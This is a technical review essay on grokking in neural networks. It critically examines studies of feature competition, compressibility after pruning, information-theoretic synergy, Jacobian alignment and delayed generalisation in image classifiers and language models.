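Tian trained a network of 2,048 units on 2,016 pairs (40% of the table for M = 71), using 15 random seeds. The network grokked with weight decay of 0.0002 but not without weight decay. The readout weights changed sharply first and the hidden weights later, in the order the theory predicts. Around epoch 100, the gradient reaching the hidden layer was larger with weight decay than without it.

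He also reports that the matrices $H_c^\top H_c$ and $H_cH_c^\top$ stayed diagonal to within 8% throughout training, as they should if the units learn independently. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the average correlation can stay low even after many units have learned the same feature. Units with different frequencies have uncorrelated activations over the full table, and if the units divide evenly among 35 frequencies, only about one in 35 pairs of units shares a frequency.

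Xu (2026), in *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in*, repeated the run to find out when repulsion becomes visible. Training accuracy reached 100% by epoch 25, and with weight decay the median run passed 50% test accuracy at epoch 102. In five runs, Xu took the 200 pairs of units with the most similar activations and checked whether the entries of B had the sign that Tian's rule predicts:

| Epoch | Median similarity of these pairs | Share with the predicted sign |
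|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 86.5% |
| 100 | 0.22 | 89.5% |
| 175 | 0.40 | 95.5% |
| 250 | 0.59 | 97.0% |
| 300 | 0.64 | 98.5% |

In a ReLU network, agreement rose from 91% at epoch 100 to 100% at epoch 500. Xu concludes that the rule holds for both activation functions and becomes clearer as the units begin to interact.

But the rule is an algebraic identity, so it could not have failed. To save computation, Xu replaced $P_{-jl}$ with a single matrix that uses all the units, $P = I - H_c B H_c^\top$. Multiplying out gives

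$$H_c^\top P H_c = \eta I - \eta^2 B,$$

so every off-diagonal entry has the opposite sign to the matching entry of B, whatever the network has learned. Agreement below 100% must therefore come from numerical error, and its rise does not date the start of repulsion.

The most similar pairs of units became more alike during training, so repulsion was not strong enough to keep them apart. Most of the increase came after epoch 100, and the network typically passed 99% test accuracy around epoch 139. In this run, strong similarity between units appeared mainly after the network had generalised, so repulsion is unlikely to have caused the generalisation.

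Xu also tried to detect interaction during training, using a measure that compares the directions of the last 20 weight updates and rises when two directions dominate the others. In squaring networks, it rose sharply at about epoch 174 in all 15 runs with weight decay and in none of the 15 without. It never rose this way in ReLU networks, which also grokked, so it is not a general sign of repulsion or grokking.

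Varying the weight decay gave a rough test of the predicted delay. Doubling it from 0.00005 to 0.0001 lowered the median epoch of 50% test accuracy from 312 to 174, and doubling it again lowered the median to 101. The delay thus fell somewhat more slowly than the theory predicts, and increasing the weight decay to 0.0005 had no further effect.

### How far the proofs reach

Tian's full analysis covers networks with one hidden layer and squared loss, and he only sketches an extension to deeper networks. The formula for the energy applies to any inputs, but the proof about its maxima requires a group task and squaring units, and it starts from the full table. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that single frequencies also come to dominate under cross-entropy loss, at least while the weights are small.

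The independent stage also depends on the hidden weights being nearly random. The derivation assumes that all pairs of inputs are about equally similar, although (3, 4) shares a number with (3, 9) but not with (5, 9). As the units learn, their activations become correlated and the approximations get worse. The matrix B corrects for part of this, but its formula still assumes that the readout has fully adapted to the current activations. The theory also does not predict how long each stage lasts, so it can't predict the length of the delay in a particular run.

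### Building competition into a network

If competition between units helps a network find useful features, adding more of it might shorten the delay. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026) tested seven mechanisms, two of which create competition, in networks of 1,000 ReLU units. Lateral inhibition subtracts from each unit 0.18 times the average activation of all the others. Decorrelation penalises the average squared correlation between units.

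Two others mattered more. Homeostasis raises the thresholds of units that are active too often and lowers those of units that are active too rarely, with a target of activity on 12% of inputs. Structural plasticity keeps only the largest 35% of the input weights and regularly updates the selection. The remaining three adjust inputs, response strengths and thresholds to suit each example.

On sparse parity, with three relevant bits out of 40, Leon switched the mechanisms on and off in different combinations, with 20 runs for each:

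| Mechanisms in use | Mean epochs to 100% test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 137 |
| All seven | 18 |
| All except lateral inhibition and decorrelation | 17 |
| All except homeostasis | 35 |
| All except structural plasticity | 53 |
| Only homeostasis | 69 |
| Only structural plasticity | 43 |
| Only homeostasis and structural plasticity | 22 |

Removing both forms of competition did no harm, and homeostasis and structural plasticity together gave nearly the full benefit. A comparison with homeostasis off and everything else on tested the effect of correlation directly. The decorrelation penalty cut the average correlation between units from 0.26 to 0.12, but networks took 35 epochs with or without it.

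The second task was to classify points from four clusters in a space of 40,000 dimensions, with two clusters in each class and no straight boundary between the classes. The networks had 200 training examples, 5% of them with the wrong label. Networks with no mechanisms, only lateral inhibition or only decorrelation fitted the training data but did not reach 90% test accuracy within 5,000 steps. Networks with only homeostasis reached perfect test accuracy after 2,571 steps on average, and those with all seven mechanisms took 2,310. On Leon's scale of specialisation, where 0 means a unit responds equally to all four clusters and 1 means it responds to only one, networks with all seven mechanisms scored 0.720, compared with 0.105 for networks with none.

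Removing lateral inhibition from the full set delayed perfect accuracy to about 2,470 steps. But removing structural plasticity caused a similar delay, even though it could have no effect in these runs, which kept every connection. The apparent benefit of inhibition may therefore be noise. In further runs that kept only 35% of the connections, networks could also generalise without homeostasis. All twelve combinations without it reached 90% test accuracy, and seven reached 100%.

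Leon's lateral inhibition acts much like a higher threshold for the whole layer, because in a layer of 1,000 units the average activation of the others is almost the same for every unit. Unlike the repulsion in Tian's theory, it does not single out units that resemble each other. The decorrelation penalty does target similar units, but on the clusters it was too weak to have much effect. In one matched comparison, it lowered the average correlation only from 0.139 to 0.137.

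## The same feature encoded in different ways

Most grokking experiments compare a network with its own state before it generalised, which can't show whether grokking produces a different kind of network from ordinary training. *Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues, 2025) instead compared networks that had grokked a task with networks that had learned it without a long delay. Both kinds of training mostly led to the same features, but the networks could differ greatly in how many of their weights they needed.

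Manning-Coe and colleagues kept the data, architecture and weight decay the same and varied only a multiplier on the initial weights. They counted a run as grokking if the delay before generalisation was longer than the time the network took to fit its training data, and as steady training otherwise. This definition is loose, and the delay in their grokking runs on modular addition was short by the standards of the field, lasting from about epoch 20 to epoch 47, or roughly 3,800 weight updates.

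### The energy of a grid of spins

One of the two tasks comes from the Ising model, a simple physical model of a magnet. Each cell of a 16 × 16 grid holds a spin σ, which is +1 (up) or −1 (down). At low temperatures most neighbouring spins align and the grid is ordered, while at high temperatures the spins are nearly random and the grid is disordered. The network's task is to classify a snapshot of the grid as ordered or disordered.

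The energy of a snapshot depends on how many neighbouring spins agree:

$$E = -\sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j} \sigma_i\,\sigma_j.$$

The magnetisation is the sum of all the spins. The edges of the grid wrap around, so there are 512 neighbouring pairs. If every spin points up, the energy is −512 and the magnetisation is 256. If the left half points up and the right half down, only the 32 pairs along the two borders disagree, so the energy is −448, but the magnetisation is 0. In a random grid both numbers are close to 0, so the half-and-half grid can be distinguished from a random one by its energy but not by its magnetisation. Manning-Coe and colleagues included some ordered snapshots with low magnetisation to encourage the network to learn energy.

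The experiment used a convolutional network, a type designed for images, with two convolutional layers followed by a layer of 100 ReLU units. The training set had 300 snapshots. About a tenth of them came from temperatures so close to the transition that they could not be classified using any physical quantity. A network could therefore classify every training snapshot correctly only by memorising some of them, and the best accuracy it could reach on new snapshots was about 95%.

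### One shared quantity or many frequencies

In the Ising networks, almost every unit in the final hidden layer followed the energy. The correlation between energy and the input to a unit's ReLU was typically about +0.99 or −0.99. This was usually true after both grokking and steady training, but in three of the grokked runs, Manning-Coe and colleagues found many units that followed the magnetisation instead.

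The second task was addition modulo 113, using a network with 512 ReLU units trained on 70% of the pairs. Here each unit responded mainly to one frequency, which varied across units. The mean IPR was 0.43 after grokking and 0.53 after steady training. A pure wave scores 1/2 in the complex Fourier basis, so a mean above that suggests either a different convention for computing IPR or some units with nearly constant weights. Networks trained with larger batches (more examples per weight update) had similar scores after grokking and after steady training, so the gap between the two means depends on the training settings.

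Whether units share one feature or divide several among themselves seems to depend on the task. Telling order from disorder requires only one number, which every unit can track. Addition requires several frequencies, and mixing them within a unit adds noise. The two networks' different architectures may also have contributed, but grokking can't be the cause, because steady training produces the same division.

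Units that follow the same quantity can encode it differently. Suppose one unit has input E + 450 and another E + 350. Both inputs correlate perfectly with energy, but after ReLU the first unit is active above −450 and the second only above −350. Subtracting the second activation from the first gives a value that rises from 0 to 100 between those energies and then stays at 100. The readout could use this difference as a soft threshold, which neither unit provides alone. Correlation also does not depend on scale, as the analog code showed. The Ising result therefore shows which feature the units follow, but not that the code is redundant.

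A network can also encode a feature nonlinearly, in which case linear correlation understates how well the network represents it. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) compares two transformers that track how deeply brackets are nested, one that only memorised its training data and one that grokked. In the memorising model, a single direction held 81% of the variance, and a linear readout accounted for 95% of the variation in depth. In the grokked model, the largest direction held only 34% of the variance. A linear readout accounted for 71% of the variation in depth, but a small nonlinear network recovered 99% from the same activations.

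### How much of a network can be removed

To measure how efficiently each network encodes its features, Manning-Coe and colleagues pruned it. They ranked the weights within each layer by size, set the smallest fraction p to zero and recorded the accuracy a(p) on unseen examples. From the area under that curve they calculated a compressibility score:

$$A = \int_0^1 a(p)\,dp, \qquad c = \frac{1}{1 - A}.$$

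If accuracy stays at 100% until 80% of the weights are gone and then drops to zero, A is 0.8 and c is 5. If accuracy falls steadily from 100% to zero as weights are removed, A is 0.5 and c is 2.

On modular addition, the grokked networks all had about the same compressibility, whatever their initial weights. Among the steadily trained networks, smaller initial weights gave higher compressibility, and the final training loss rose almost exactly in proportion to it. Manning-Coe and colleagues call this range of settings the compressive regime. It disappeared when they raised the batch size from 64 to 200, and it never appeared in the Ising task. So steady training can produce more compressible networks only under some conditions.

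The highest figure, a 25-fold compression, comes from separate runs with ten times the weight decay. The best of those networks could lose 95% of its weights with a 5% drop in accuracy. The paper's abstract describes this as five times the compression achieved in grokking. Its more detailed account compares this network with the most compressible ones in the main experiments, which were all trained with the weaker weight decay. The factor of five therefore combines the effects of weight decay and grokking.

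It is fairer to compare networks trained with the same, stronger weight decay. A network with an initial weight multiplier of 2 needed about 32% of its weights to keep 95% accuracy, while one with a multiplier of 1 needed only 5%. But in the main experiments, networks grokked at multipliers above about 0.4, so both of these networks would count as grokked unless the stronger weight decay moved that boundary.

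It is also unclear whether the most compressed networks still used the same code. Their mean IPR was almost ten times lower, which Manning-Coe and colleagues take as a sign that the Fourier representation was breaking down. But the mean could also be low because most units had faded to tiny random weights, since it counts every unit equally and a faded unit scores only about 0.02. If 10% of the units kept a single frequency and the rest faded, the mean would be about 0.07. Plotting each unit's IPR against the size of its weights would show whether the low mean came from having only a few well-tuned units or from having many badly tuned ones. The networks were close to failure either way, since another 30% of weight decay stopped them from learning at all.

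A pruning score based on accuracy can also change when the number of directions needed to preserve the network's outputs does not. Mehendale and Chopra (2026) show this in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* with a squaring network trained on addition modulo 97. They kept only the strongest directions in the network's first weight matrix. Just after grokking, the network needed 110 of 128 directions to keep 99% of its accuracy, but by step 20,000 it needed only 65. Keeping the outputs within 10% of their original values took about 122 directions both before grokking and at step 20,000.

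The margin, the lead of the right answer over the best wrong one, had grown more than fourfold, so the outputs could shift further before any answer became wrong. The network seemed simpler according to one count, although its outputs depended on as many directions as before. Manning-Coe and colleagues' score also depends only on accuracy, so differences in margin could account for part of the score.

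In both studies, the networks became more compact and then less so. In Mehendale and Chopra's network, the number of directions needed for accuracy later rose from 65 to 89. In Manning-Coe and colleagues' grokked networks, compressibility peaked just after accuracy levelled off and then declined while the IPR kept rising, so these networks were easiest to prune before their units were most sharply tuned. Peak compressibility was 67% above its final value, compared with 50% in steadily trained networks.

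The pruning method matters too. When Manning-Coe and colleagues removed the weights with the least estimated effect on the output, instead of the smallest ones, steady training had no consistent advantage in either task. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), a grokked transformer trained on both addition and multiplication was very hard to prune, evidently because it depended on small changes to its weights. Keeping only the largest half of the changes since the start of training preserved 99.3% of their total squared size, but accuracy fell to chance. It began to recover only when 80% of the changes were kept.

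### Progress during the plateau

On modular addition, Manning-Coe and colleagues found that the mean IPR rose throughout the plateau, in line with earlier work by Gromov and by Nanda and colleagues. But a rising IPR does not reliably predict generalisation, since Mehendale and Chopra saw it rise in every network they trained that never generalised, including five trained on random answers.

In the Ising task, the activations' correlations with energy and magnetisation stayed roughly constant in every layer during the plateau and changed only when the network began to generalise. To find out what training was doing during this period, Manning-Coe and colleagues examined the direction of the weight changes, giving more importance to weights with a larger effect on the output. Early in the Ising runs, the changes pointed almost straight towards zero, so most weights were shrinking in nearly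 the same proportion. This changes the size of the activations but barely affects their correlations with energy. On modular addition, the changes pointed towards zero much less directly, as one would expect if features were forming at the same time.

The Ising network may still have been developing in ways that these metrics can't detect. They measure only linear correlation with a few named quantities, and the bracket example shows that a network can improve while such a correlation falls. Fitting a new readout to the activations at intervals, as Kumar and Sankaranarayanan did for modular addition, would test this more directly.

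### An Ising network that becomes sparse

In *Grokking in the Ising Model*, Hutchison and Yevick (2025) found a different pattern in a fully connected network trained to sort 8 × 8 grids into four energy bands. The network had four hidden layers of 48 ReLU units each, and its initial weights were seven times the usual size. It fitted its 4,000 training grids early and reached about 83% accuracy on new grids much later.

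Between epochs 10,000 and 17,000, while the network was grokking, many units became inactive and many weights fell close to zero. To measure this, Hutchison and Yevick counted the weights smaller than 0.01 in each of the three matrices between hidden layers. The share of small weights was highest in the deepest matrix and lowest in the first, and it changed little after the network generalised. They suggest that the early layers process local detail, which takes many units, while the later layers need only a few to represent global properties of the grid.

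The rows of the activation matrix changed in the same period. When the network had just fitted its training data, a two-dimensional plot of the activation vectors showed no clear structure. By epoch 17,000, the vectors had formed clusters that matched the four energy bands. So in a single run, the activation vectors for inputs with the same answer became similar while the number of active units fell, two patterns that people tend to confuse.

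One Ising study found that nearly all final-layer units tracked the energy, while the other found that most of them became inactive. The correlation used in the first study does not depend on the size of a unit's activation, so the same layer could produce both results if a few strong units carried the information and many weak ones also tracked the energy. The networks also differed in architecture, weight decay and the exact task, and neither study measured what the other did.

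### Whether weight decay explains the sparsity

Weight decay is an obvious candidate for the cause of the sparsity, and Hutchison and Yevick's network did not generalise without it. Their comparison network, which never became sparse, had no weight decay but also had ordinary initial weights, so we can't tell which of the two changes mattered.

The pattern across layers is evidence that weight decay does not act alone. All three matrices were the same size and started with the same distribution of weights, so decay alone would have left each with the same share of small weights. The difference must come from the loss, which keeps more weights from shrinking in the early layers than in the late ones. A ReLU unit that outputs zero on every training input gets no gradient from the loss, so nothing opposes the decay of its incoming and outgoing weights, and sparsity can spread from one layer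 to the next.

Sparsity was not necessary for generalisation either. Hutchison and Yevick also trained networks with dropout, which switches off a random share of the units at each training step. When dropout switched off more than about 5% of the units, training and test accuracy rose together, and the number of significant units stayed roughly constant.

Timing depends on what counts as inactive. Prakash and Martin define activation sparsity as the share of cases, over all units and inputs, in which an activation is below a threshold. A layer of one-frequency ReLU units would score about 50% even if every unit were useful, because each outputs zero for about half the inputs. Salah and Yevick (2025), in *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, tracked the percentage of inactive units in a 256-unit network learning addition modulo 53. It fell rapidly while the network was fitting its training data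 and rose in later epochs, and stronger weight decay made the turning point come earlier. A measurement that starts on the plateau would miss the initial fall. The paper's abstract and conclusion instead describe a fall during generalisation, which doesn't fit this account.

Other penalties can replace weight decay. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, trained networks on modular addition with a penalty either on the absolute values of the weights, which favours sparse solutions, or on the singular values of the weight matrices, which favours low-rank ones. Both penalties produced grokking, and the delay was longer when the penalty or the learning rate was smaller, as with weight decay. With the penalty on absolute values, the sum of squared weights increased even as the network generalised. Pressure towards several kinds of simple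 solution can therefore lead to grokking, if a solution of that kind solves the task.

In *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) trained a network on addition modulo 67 until it generalised. They then removed its smallest weights, typically 60% of the total, reset the others to their initial values and trained it again. This time the network generalised almost as soon as it had fitted its training data. Full networks with the same initial weight norm had no such advantage. Neither did networks that standard pruning methods had made equally sparse, so sparsity alone is not enough to shorten the delay between fitting and generalising.

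So it matters both which weights remain and how many. Part of the advantage comes from selecting the weights from a network that had already solved the task. Jeong and colleagues similarly gave networks the useful directions in advance.

Compression may also be a result of generalisation rather than its cause. Mehendale and Chopra trained 29 transformers that grokked between steps 6,500 and 21,000. The effective rank of the matrix leading into the hidden units fell fastest about 900 steps after test accuracy reached 95%, however late that was. It fell by about 60% from step 4,000 to the end of training, compared with 15–23% in seven transformers that never generalised. Six of those seven had weaker weight decay, but the seventh had the same weight decay as the transformers that grokked, so weight decay alone did not produce the larger fall.

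They also limited the rank of this matrix from the start, which did not make generalisation happen earlier. They did this by writing the matrix as a product of two others, which by itself changed the grokking time, so a fair comparison needed a control that was also written as a product but had no rank limit. In a separate set of perceptrons, low rank delayed grokking, but without that control it would have appeared to speed it up.

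### Redundancy and synergy

Pruning tests whether a network still works without some of its parts. Information theory describes more generally how units share information. Two units carry redundant information about an answer if each provides the same information alone, and synergistic information if it is available only from both together.

The exclusive-or function (XOR) is the standard example of synergy. Let two units record two independent random bits, and let the answer be 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Knowing the first bit leaves the answer at 50–50, and so does knowing the second, but the two together determine it. The table compares this with two simpler cases:

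| Case | Information from unit 1 | Information from unit 2 | Information from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both units copy a one-bit answer | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The answer is the XOR of the two units | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| The answer is the pair of bits itself | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |

The first case is pure redundancy and the second pure synergy. In the third, each unit seems to provide unique information that the other lacks. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, set out the general formula:

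$$\text{total} = \text{redundant} + \text{unique}_1 + \text{unique}_2 + \text{synergistic}.$$

The redundant term plus a unit's unique term equals the information from that unit alone, and all four terms add up to the information from both units together. That gives three equations for four unknowns, so researchers have to add a rule. A common one sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two single-unit amounts. It works in the first two cases of the table. In the third, it gives one bit of redundancy, one bit of synergy and no unique information, even though the two units share no information. Riedl and Rosas warn that this rule may not suit every setting. It can be badly misleading for units that each specialise in a different feature.

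Synergy is compatible with specialisation but conflicts with duplication. In the XOR case, each unit responds only to its own bit, so both are perfectly specialised. Each unit carries unique information about its bit, and together they carry synergistic information about the answer. Riedl and Rosas list differentiation between the parts as a requirement for synergy, because identical copies can only be redundant.

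Both can occur in one layer. In Gromov's solution for modular addition, many units jointly cancel the unwanted terms, but with enough units no single one is essential. Salah and Yevick tested their trained network by switching off units at random. Early in generalisation, losing even a small share of units lowered test accuracy. Once the network had generalised, losing up to 20% had little effect, and accuracy did not fall substantially until about half were gone. A code that relied on every unit, as in the XOR example, would have failed much sooner.

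### Synergy during grokking

Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, attribute grokking to synergy between units. They used O-information, which measures the balance of redundancy and synergy in a group of variables. For three variables it is

$$\Omega = I(X_1; X_2) - I(X_1; X_2 \mid X_3),$$

where I is the information that two variables share, and the second term is what they share once the third is known. Three copies of one random bit give +1, which means redundancy. Two random bits and their XOR give −1, which means synergy.

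Clauw and colleagues grouped the hidden units into ten clusters and searched every combination of clusters for the most synergistic and the most redundant. They tracked these two extremes through training and found distinct phases of synergy and redundancy.

The method limits what we can conclude from the result. O-information here measures how the activations relate to one another, not how much information they carry about the right answer. Ten clusters give 1,013 combinations of two or more, and the most extreme of so many noisy estimates can look large by chance. Clauw and colleagues also rescaled the synergy and redundancy curves separately to run from 0 to 1, so the curves show when each quantity changes but not which is larger. Because the measure is computed on clusters, it can't show whether single units have specialised.

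Riedl and Rosas build on this work, conjecturing that grokking is a shift from redundant to synergistic information. If an answer depends on features only in combination, as in XOR, changing the weight on one feature brings no improvement, so the gradient is weak at first. The network can memorise in the meantime, but it can't generalise until several weights happen to work together. This fits sparse parity, where no single bit predicts the answer. They predict that synergy will jump when the network generalises, and that penalising synergy will delay generalisation but not memorisation. They regard Clauw and colleagues' findings as partial support.

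Pomarico, Cilli and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification*, found the opposite change, from synergy to redundancy. They trained a tensor network, a type of model borrowed from quantum physics, to sort small images into dresses, sneakers and bags. But they measured O-information among the three output scores, not among hidden units. In a good classifier, a high score for one class goes with low scores for the others, so successful training would make the outputs redundant. The model's training accuracy also levelled off near 70%, so it never fitted its training data, and it is doubtful whether its improvement counts as grokking.

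Manning-Coe and colleagues' Ising network would be a harder test for the conjecture. If nearly all the units in its final hidden layer follow the same energy, most of their information about the answer should be redundant after grokking. Any jump in synergy would have to come from the earlier layers, where the network combines neighbouring spins, or from differences between the units' thresholds.

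## Evidence from images and language models

In modular addition, experimenters can compare each unit with a known solution. Nobody has an exact solution for recognising a digit or continuing a sentence, so a measure like IPR has no reference to compare units with. Research on these tasks mostly compares how networks represent different inputs, which reveals much less about what single units respond to.

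### Kernel change and class geometry in image classifiers

Zheng, Daruwalla and colleagues (2024), in *Delays in generalization match delayed changes in representational geometry*, tested the lazy-to-rich theory on image classification. They tracked how far the tangent kernel had moved from its initial state and how well the activations separated the classes. Chou and colleagues give the formula for the kernel distance:

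$$d(K_1, K_2) = 1 - \frac{\langle K_1, K_2\rangle}{\lVert K_1\rVert\,\lVert K_2\rVert}.$$

The numerator sums the products of matching entries, and the denominator removes the effect of overall size. Suppose two inputs each have a similarity of 1 to themselves and start with a similarity of 0 to each other. If their similarity to each other rises to 0.5, the distance is 0.11.

The kernel had changed substantially well before test accuracy rose, so these networks did not stay lazy until grokking. The class geometry changed later, with manifold capacity (2 divided by the critical dimension) rising rapidly at the same time as test accuracy. Networks that generalised without a delay did not show this sharp change.

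The two results are compatible because kernel distance measures how much the kernel changes, not whether the change helps. In the example above, the distance is 0.11 whether the two inputs belong to the same class or to different ones, though greater similarity would help in the first case and hurt in the second. Early kernel change is therefore good evidence that features are changing, but weak evidence that they are becoming useful.

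The sharp rise in capacity that Zheng and colleagues found seems to conflict with the gradual fall in critical dimension that Chou and colleagues found on algorithmic tasks. Part of the difference may arise because capacity is inversely proportional to critical dimension. If critical dimension falls steadily from 40 to 4, capacity rises from 0.05 to 0.5, but only 9% of that rise happens in the first half of the fall. Capacity also measures how easily a linear readout can separate the classes, so it should rise along with test accuracy. The fact that they rise at the same time therefore doesn't show that the change in geometry caused the network to generalise.

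### A delay that comes from the training recipe

The best-known case of grokking on images is the *Omnigrok* experiment, which used enlarged initial weights and a small training set of handwritten digits. Chou and colleagues repeated it with two hidden layers of 200 ReLU units and argue that the delay in generalisation is spurious. As in their other experiments, they fitted a new readout to the encoder's activations at intervals during training and measured the critical dimension.

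Before test accuracy rose, the new readout got worse at classifying unseen digits and the critical dimension increased, so training was damaging the representation. The network's own readout also overfitted, with a much larger gap between training and test accuracy than the new readout had.

The rise in critical dimension is stronger evidence of damage than the accuracy of the new readouts, because critical dimension does not depend on the size of the activations. Readout accuracy may depend partly on their size, since Chou and colleagues trained each new readout for only 200 updates. Multiplying the weights of both hidden layers by six makes the initial activations about 36 times larger, and they shrink as the weights decay.

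Under more ordinary training, both the delay and the damage disappeared, but the comparison changed three settings at once:

| Setting | Delayed run | Comparison run |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 6 times the usual size | Usual size |
| Training images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Epochs | 200,000 | 1,000 |

The comparison shows that the recipe as a whole produces the delay. It can't show whether large weights would damage the representation even with plenty of data, or whether using only 1,000 images would damage it even with ordinary weights.

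Chou and colleagues also object that the delayed network reached only about 80% accuracy, while a support vector machine (SVM, an older method that looks for the widest gap between classes) can reach nearly 98%. That figure is too high for a training set of 1,000 images. *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* (2012) reports test errors for several sizes of training set, which correspond to these accuracies:

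| Training images | SVM on raw pixels | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 91.8% | 96.8% |
| 10,000 | 96.9% | 99.2% |
| 20,000 | 97.8% | 99.2% |
| 60,000 | 98.6% | 99.5% |

The SVM needs about 20,000 images to approach 98% accuracy. With 1,000 images, it beats the delayed network by 12 percentage points instead of 18. The objection still holds, because the delayed network makes more than twice as many errors as a simple method given the same amount of data.

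The same doubt applies to other experiments that induce a delay. Prakash and Martin's digit network was trained in much the same way, so its late loss of generalisation may be weak evidence about image classifiers trained normally. Hutchison and Yevick's Ising network also started with enlarged weights and never generalised fully. In both cases, one could compare the network's final accuracy with that of a simple method on the same training set, and use new readouts to check whether the encoder was improving during the delay or recovering from earlier damage. The networks that reach perfect accuracy on modular addition easily pass the first test.

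*Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) produces grokking in ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, using a dataset designed for that purpose. Grokking can therefore occur in this kind of architecture, but the result does not show that it occurs with ordinary photographs.

Chou and colleagues found similar damage in another induced effect, in which test error falls, rises and falls again. They trained ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 photographs with up to 20% of the training labels wrong. While test error rose, the critical dimension also rose, and the accuracy of new readouts stopped improving. With correct labels, neither the rise in test error nor the signs of damage appeared.

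### Linear regions and Jacobians

A different account of grokking looks at how the network's output responds to small changes in the input. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into linear regions. Within one region the same units are active, so the whole network reduces to a matrix and a constant vector:

$$f(x) = J_x\,x + b_x.$$

The Jacobian $J_x$ has a row for each class, and each entry gives the change in that class's score per unit change in one pixel.

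Humayun and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a network's linear regions migrate during training, away from the training examples and towards the boundaries between classes. They used this to explain delayed robustness, in which a network learns to tolerate small disturbances to its inputs long after fitting its training data. They measured the density of linear regions near chosen inputs, which fell, rose and fell again in runs that grokked. Chou and colleagues note that this measure has settings that need tuning for each architecture and applies only to networks with piecewise linear activation functions such as ReLU.

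Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *GrokAlign*, link this migration to alignment between the Jacobian and the input. A network is Jacobian-aligned at x if every row of its Jacobian is a multiple of x:

$$J_x = c\,x^\top.$$

For the input (3, 4), the rows (6, 8) and (−3, −4) are aligned, with c = (2, −1). This alignment is between the network's sensitivity at one input and that input, not between the activations of two inputs or the responses of two units.

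Alignment makes it harder to change the network's answer. Suppose there are two classes, $b_x$ is zero and all the rows of the Jacobian are multiples of one direction v. The answer changes when the input's component along v changes sign, so the smallest disturbance that can do this has length |x| cos θ, where θ is the angle between x and v. The input (3, 4) has length 5. If v points along the first axis, a disturbance of length 3 is enough to reach the boundary, but if v points along x, it takes a disturbance of length 5. (The calculation ignores any change of linear region on the way.)

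Full Jacobians take a lot of computation, so Walker and colleagues usually track the sum of the rows, called the centroid, and measure its cosine similarity to the input. Centroid alignment is a weaker condition than alignment of each row. For example, if the input is (3, 4) and the rows are (3, 0) and (0, 4), the centroid is perfectly aligned with the input although neither row is.

Walker and colleagues prove that, if $b_x$ is zero and the Jacobian's size is limited, minimising the training loss aligns the Jacobian at every training input. This happens because a row of a given size produces the largest score when it points along x. They conclude that alignment causes grokking, but the theorem would also hold if the training labels were random, so a network could be aligned at every training input without having learned any rule.

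They also treat a change in the dot product of x and its centroid as a sign of feature learning. In a network with one output and no constant terms, that dot product is the output f(x), so it also changes in lazy learning whenever the network is still fitting its data.

In one test, Walker and colleagues trained a network of 2,048 ReLU units on 400 examples, each with 40,000 components. The label was the product of the first two components, which were +1 or −1. The other 39,998 were noise, with values of +0.05 or −0.05. Alignment hardly rose while the network memorised, rose as it generalised, and rose again as it became robust to extra noise.

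The match in timing is suggestive, but perfect alignment would be a poor goal here. The noise makes up 98% of each input's squared length, so a fully aligned Jacobian would depend mostly on noise. A network that used only the two relevant components would have an alignment of just

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{2 + 39{,}998 \times 0.05^2}} \approx 0.14.$$

Such a network would nevertheless be unaffected by any disturbance to the noise components.

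Walker and colleagues try to encourage alignment by adding the average size of the Jacobian at the training inputs to the loss. They report that networks grok much sooner with this penalty than with weight decay. But the penalty acts directly on the Jacobian's size, not its angle to the input, so it might help for other reasons, as might Kazanskii's dimension penalty.

The speed-up also depends on how strong the competing weight decay is. In a robustness test on 1,024 CIFAR-10 photographs, Walker and colleagues gave the Jacobian penalty and weight decay the same coefficient, 0.001, but the two multiply different quantities, so they may not be equally strong. Enforcing a small Jacobian can shorten the delay, but the role of alignment is uncertain.

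Like the similarity matrix, the Jacobian can't show whether units have specialised, because two networks that compute the same function have the same Jacobian even if their internal codes differ.

### Routes through a language model

In a mixture-of-experts language model, some layers contain many small networks, called experts. A router selects a few of them to process each token (a word or part of a word), and the selections from layer to layer form the token's route. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) studied these routes in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with seven billion parameters.

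Pretraining differs from most grokking experiments because the model sees nearly all its text only once. Li and colleagues counted a text as memorised from the checkpoint at which its loss became low and stayed close to its final value. By this definition, a text can count as memorised before the model has trained on it, if the model has already learned enough from similar text. Low loss may therefore be a sign of generalisation.

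The researchers examined mathematics, code, common sense and organic chemistry, with 10,000 training samples and 10,000 test samples in each domain. They grouped the training texts by when their loss settled and the test questions by when the model began to answer them correctly, then paired groups with similar content. In the mathematics pairs they plotted, test accuracy rose after the training loss had settled, and the delay was longer for texts whose loss settled later.

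Li and colleagues call this local grokking because different groups of data generalise at different times. There was no single moment at which the model had memorised most of its data, and no single later jump in performance. However, the grouping exaggerates the jumps, because questions grouped by the step at which the model starts answering them reliably will necessarily show a rise by that step. The evidence for a delay therefore rests on how training groups were paired with test groups. The pairs were matched by similarity of meaning, which can't show that the training texts taught the model to answer the paired questions.

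Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, raise two further objections. Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, so the gains may not come from pretraining alone. They also used the training loss to define memorisation, without a matching set of held-out examples.

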